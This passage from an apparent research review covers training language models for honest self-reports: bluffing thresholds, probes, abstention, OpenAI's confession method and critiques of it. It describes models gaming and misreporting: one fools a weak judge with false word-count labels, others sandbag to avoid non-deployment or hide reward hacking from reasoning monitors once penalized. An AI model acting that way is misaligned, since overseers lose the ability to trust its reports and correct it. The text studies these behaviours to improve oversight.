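| 0.388 | 0.95 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.510 | 1.25 | 26 | 0 | 39 | 97 |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 51 | 50 | 74 | 79 |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 87 | 87 | 93 | 45 |

Just below the threshold, the model ended up calling every program correct. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run above the threshold ended with the model almost never giving the honest answer. For programming, the experiments only narrow the threshold to a ratio between 0.95 and 2, and each setting was run only once.

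### The early dip and the cost of overpaying

At a ratio of 1.25, the honest answer should pay better from the start, yet the coder stopped giving it almost entirely before partly recovering. The reason is that half the programs in training were correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, so updates make it more likely, and the change carries over to buggy programs. Honest answers increase at first only if

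p̃ × r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate with extra weight on programs where the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the pull from correct programs. In the programming task,

κ = s × W_o / W_t

where W_o and W_t measure how undecided the model still is about correct and buggy programs, and s measures how far an update on one kind changes the verdict on the other. At the start, honest answers need a ratio of about 2.1 to increase. Once the model consistently calls correct programs correct, W_o approaches zero, the pull disappears and honest answers can recover if enough attempts remain.

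In a run at the same ratio of 1.25 but with only buggy programs, the coder called 92% of buggy programs buggy after 10 steps, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. This supports the explanation, but with no correct programs to train on, the coder was calling every correct program buggy by step 30.

A very high reward for the honest answer has a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, the coder called 93% of buggy programs buggy but only 45% of correct programs correct. The other code model, Phi-3.5-mini, called 52% of correct programs correct, down from 74%. According to the theory, this effect begins at a ratio of about 2.2. The highest reward would have looked best to a researcher who tracked only the share of bugs reported, which the paper calls honesty.

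### How a checker helps the model recover

The success rate also changes during training, so a run that starts just below the threshold can still recover. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this with logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A model bluffs when it claims that the statement follows without giving a valid proof. When the statement doesn't follow, the honest answer is a list of everything that does, which a program can check.

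One experiment compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, as often as the model had succeeded before training, so the two rewards had the same average value at first. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker became less honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or lower.

The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at producing them. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which pushed the ratio above 1 before honest attempts disappeared. The paper's title refers to this race between improving attempts and spreading bluffs. An external check therefore sets the average reward and also gives the model information about which attempts worked.

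Models may stay more honest if the reward for checked answers starts high and is cut once they have improved. On harder puzzles, three runs that did this stayed at least 67% honest. Three runs that started with the lower reward fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and none was above 47% after 160 steps.

### After the collapse, a probe still finds the answer

In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing by calling every statement derivable, the internal activations still differed between derivable and underivable puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov found this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They trained the probe to separate the two kinds of puzzle before reinforcement learning, then applied the same probe to the collapsed models. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

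The probe's yes-or-no verdicts were much worse. With the original cutoff, it called 55% to 98% of underivable puzzles derivable, because training had shifted their scores in that direction. The scores still separated the two kinds of puzzle, but anyone using the probe to catch bluffs would have needed to adjust the cutoff. Bottman and Oblomkov take this result as evidence that the models were bluffing and had not become confused. That reading is reasonable, but a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may no longer have been able to use it to answer. They tested this only on the easier logic puzzles.

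### Abstaining from one's own answers

A separate experiment concerns the model's own answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved school mathematics problems and could reply "I don't know". A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. For a success rate of 0.701, Kalai and colleagues' rule for such deductions puts the threshold at

λ = 0.701 / (1 − 0.701) ≈ 2.34

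Abstaining is the safe option here, so the model may learn to claim that it doesn't know answers it does know. When the penalty was four times the threshold, the model abstained on at least 99% of the test problems in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. When the penalty was a quarter of the threshold, it abstained on only 1% to 3%.

With the penalty at 1.25 times the threshold, the model still answered 94% of the problems, although the theory for a fixed success rate predicts that it should stop answering. At this penalty, answering earns more reward on average than abstaining once accuracy exceeds about 75%, and the model passed that level within 40 steps. It also abstained more often where it was weaker, on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight before training, compared with 1% of the rest.

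## December 2025 onward: a separate report rewarded only for honesty

Besides making mistakes in proofs and programs, a model can break an instruction, write code that passes the tests without doing the job, or present a guess as a fact, and it may know that it has done so. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) introduced a method that trains a model to admit such things in a separate report after its answer. Manas Joglekar and colleagues described the method in a longer paper and tried it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then a frontier model.

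### What a confession contains

Once the model has answered, a system message asks it for a report on that answer, called a confession. The confession has three parts:

- a list of the instructions, constraints and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
- an analysis of whether the answer met each one
- a list of anything the model found uncertain or ambiguous, or had to make a difficult judgement about

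Suppose a user asks the model to solve the counting problem and to check the total by listing all the numbers. The model answers 53 and falsely claims to have made the list. An honest confession would name both requests and state that the model skipped the check. It might still report that 53 is correct, because the model hasn't detected its failure to account for the overlap.

During training, a second model judges whether the confession lists all the instructions, describes compliance accurately and covers the uncertainties. The judge has no labels showing whether the answer complied. (If OpenAI had such labels, it could penalize violations directly.) The judge is a weaker external check than an answer key, but because it needs no labels, OpenAI can add confessions to any of its training tasks, not only those built to tempt a model into misbehaving.

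The answer's reward doesn't depend on what the model admits in its confession, and the confession's reward applies only to the confession.

### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

If a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, it can always give itself the highest grade. Here another model judges the report, but models also learn to fool judges, as Zhou's hidden-anchor audit showed. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, accepts that their judge has flaws but argues that telling the truth will usually be easier for a model than exploiting those flaws.

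Their example is a hard programming task. The model has a 10% chance of writing code that passes the tests honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the reward model with a trick, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If the model cheats and a false denial would fool the confession judge half the time, it still does better by admitting the trick, provided the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time.

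In general, if the judge accepts a share *a* of honest admissions and a share *d* of false denials, honesty earns more when

a > d

Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. A model that cheated on purpose can show how it did it, so an honest admission is easy to write. It is also easy to check, because the judge only has to confirm one fault that the model has pointed out, whereas rejecting a denial means finding the fault unaided. (DeepSeek's generator was rewarded for admitting a faulty proof only if the verifier found the fault by itself.)

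The table shows why the two rewards have to be separate. It assumes that the trick has worked, so the answer has earned 1, and that an accepted confession also earns 1. The judge accepts 50% of false denials and 90% of honest admissions, though the 90% is an invented figure.

| Arrangement | Model admits the trick | Model denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
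| Admission cancels the answer's reward | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

In the second arrangement, admitting the trick would raise the model's reward only if *a* were greater than 1 + *d*, which is impossible. The disadvantage of separate rewards is that the model still gains from cheating and gets a second reward for admitting it. OpenAI therefore presents confessions as a way to discover bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

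The answer must not earn any of the confession's reward either. Barak and colleagues expect the most flagrant misconduct to be the easiest to confess convincingly, so a model might gain by misbehaving flagrantly if its answers earned part of that reward.

The condition *a* > *d* has to hold for each kind of misconduct, and it seems least secure where the misconduct leaves little evidence. A judge can read code that tricks a test, but a deliberately wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments also suggest that a narrow margin may not be enough, since practice at rightly approving correct programs led to bluffing about buggy ones. A model that usually follows its instructions would get a lot of similar practice at reporting that it complied.

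The judge also has to be reasonably good at rejecting false admissions. Otherwise the model could earn the reward by confessing to things it hadn't done.

### A judge that could not count

Joglekar and colleagues tested the argument by having a weaker model judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a number of words for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. One prompt asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that it might only approximate the counts. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, even when the count was wrong. In OpenAI's English translation of the letter, one sentence marked "(12)" has 20 words.

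As training went on, the model got better at fooling the judge. At first the judge caught about half of the answers that broke the word limits, but it caught fewer and fewer over time. Over the same period, the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly 100% of these failures. Its confessions were also highly accurate when the answer did comply, so it had not simply learned to confess every time.

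This is the best evidence for the argument, because the same weak judge rewarded both outputs and the model learned to fool it with only one of them. But Joglekar and colleagues did not run the experiment without the confession reward, so the model might have admitted its failures anyway.

The confession about the chef's letter is also less complete than it looks. In the published paraphrase, the model reports that the first sentence doesn't appear to have 12 words. It also mentions the labels, but describes them as part of an attempt to comply, not as something that could mislead a reader.

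### How often the model confesses

The main tests differed from the training tasks and used situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating, scheming, disobeying instructions and making up facts. On average, the model failed to comply and did not confess in 4.4% of cases.

By this definition, 4.4% is a share of all responses, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. That share would be about 7% if the model misbehaved in 60% of its responses, and 22% if it misbehaved in 20%.

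Training accounts for only part of the result, because GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well when asked. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. For each test, a separate judge used a definition of the bad behaviour to sort the confessions into five groups. In a full confession, the model named an objective it had failed to meet and gave the bad behaviour as the reason. In the other four groups, it mentioned the behaviour without linking it to a failure, was unsure whether it had happened, left it out or denied it.

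Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training made full confessions more common and expressions of uncertainty less common. The size of the change varied considerably between tests.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter article *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* gives a stronger impression, reporting that the trained model was "much more likely to confess misbehavior than default". The difference is probably in what counts as the default, because the article's chart compares how often the model admitted a violation in its answer with how often it admitted one in the confession afterwards. Asking for a confession could produce most of a large gap between the two, even without training the model to write confessions.

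Confessions also worked when the model answered without written reasoning. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes that the model hadn't detected. A reward for honesty can do little about these, because a report can be honest and still wrong. Confessions are therefore a poor way to find out that 53 is the wrong answer, though they may reveal that the model skipped a check.

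On one test, full confessions became less common after training. The test measured sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, by telling the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. When Barak and colleagues read the apparent failures, they found mostly borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the limit. The original paper had used a looser standard for this test, which required the model only to admit the wrong answers.

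The stricter standard seems more useful, because a confession that omits the reason describes an ordinary poor performance. A developer reading it might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

### More honest, or only more thorough?

Later in December, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, compared the confessions paper with two other recent attempts to train models to report honestly on themselves. Marks distinguished two ways such training might work. It could correct a model that would otherwise lie, or it could create a separate channel in which the model tells the truth even if it lies elsewhere.

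Good evidence supports the first. Marks's own group trained models on honest reports about some subjects and tested them on others. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52% across five tests, three of which used models the researchers had trained to lie.

This seems to work only if the training includes situations where the model would have lied. The other attempt, by Li and colleagues, trained a model to answer simple factual questions wrongly half the time and then to admit any wrong answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the model also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives in quite different tests. But when Li and colleagues trained only the admissions, without the wrong answers, the effect on those tests was close to zero. The model had already been honest about its answers 100% of the time before training, so there was nothing to correct.

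Marks found less support for a separate honest channel. His group trained a model to be honest inside a marked block of text and tried several ways of making it treat that block differently from its ordinary answers. None worked better than training the model to be more honest in general and adding the block only when asking it questions. The model still lied about the same things inside the block as outside it.

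OpenAI's method relies partly on this second idea, and Marks doubted that the method had made the model more honest. The model already confessed fairly well before training, and nothing in the training tasks or the tests clearly pushed it to lie in a confession. Marks's best guess was that the model had learned to write more thorough confessions.

Boaz Barak and Gabriel Wu of the OpenAI team replied. Marks had at first suspected that the model was merely learning its judge's preferences, but withdrew the suggestion after Wu pointed out that the judge in the tests had different instructions from the one in training and asked about one specific behaviour at a time. On the main point, though, the replies mostly support Marks. Wu and his colleagues had examined cases where the untrained model failed to confess and found no deliberate omissions, so there may have been no lies for training to remove.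 Barak agreed that the team had not chosen the tests to provoke dishonest confessions.

Wu also described how the training might cause false confessions. The judge tended to score longer confessions higher, and a longer confession has more sentences that might count as an admission. On some tests, the trained model did confess slightly more often to things it had not done.

The experiment with the weak judge is harder for Marks to explain, because the model learned to deceive the judge without being taught to lie. The experiment had no control run in which the model learned the same trick without a reward for confessing, and the three disagreed about what one would show. Wu expected the confessions to be much less accurate than those of the model rewarded for confessing, and Barak expected their accuracy to stay the same. Marks thought it might even rise, because in some unpublished experiments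 with code, learning to cheat had seemed to make a model better at recognizing cheating. If that is right, the model might have admitted nearly all its failures even without the confession reward. Barak said the team would consider the run but that it was technically awkward.

Wu's last argument was that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest. That seems fair for a model that omits things out of carelessness. It is less reassuring for a model that has learned to conceal its conduct, since such a model could write a long and careful confession that leaves out what it is concealing.

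Barak saw larger-scale training as the way to settle the matter. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since trained its released models this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has chapters on the model's alignment and on how well people can monitor it, but none of their headings mentions confessions. That is weak evidence either way, because a company can use a training method without giving it a heading.

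### Which weights write the report

Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so it could affect the answers even though the confession doesn't affect their reward. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter is off while the model answers and on while it writes the report, so training the reporter can't change how the model behaves the rest of the time.

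Barak and colleagues see an advantage in having the model that answered also write the confession, because it can draw on the internal activations from its original answer, including reasoning that it never wrote down. A simple test would be whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's, but they have not run it yet. Blandfort and Pawar found no comparable advantage when models predicted their own behaviour.

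### When the penalty falls on written reasoning

Developers can also look for misconduct in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Barak and colleagues see this monitoring as complementary to confessions. Training doesn't reward the reasoning for honesty, but it needn't punish admissions of misconduct either, so the reasoning may openly include a trick that the answer leaves out. Reasoning can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a confession follows a fixed format. But confessions could still work if future models' reasoning became hard to read.

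In a first comparison, they gave a monitor the model's reasoning, its confession or both. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though the confession helped in some tests. In many of these tests, the monitor had to judge whether something like a hint had influenced the answer. Such influence isn't misconduct, so a model has little reason to mention it in a confession.

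Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only as long as training doesn't punish what the model writes in it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Dragan and Popa gave this as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has further details, which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

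Over the course of training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty reduced the talk about hacking, although it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking.

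The 61% mostly reflects the model writing less about its shortcuts, since it still mentioned 63.6% of them at the end, down from 88.8%. If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the beginning there were 126 at the end. The number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning alone would have thought it was cheating less.

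Google's penalty had the same flaw as the second row of the table of rewards, where the model loses reward for admitting a trick but not for denying it. OpenAI avoids this by ignoring confessions when it scores the answer, but this also limits how it can use them. The Center for AI Safety warns that confessions, like other monitoring tools, could become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. Such training would favour models that behave well, but also models that behave badly and don't admit it.

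Even if confessing never lowers a model's reward, the model might still have a reason not to confess if it understood what people do with its confessions. Africa and Ting raised this possibility for models that grade themselves. The sandbagging test is a small example, since the model is told that whether anyone uses it will depend on its score.
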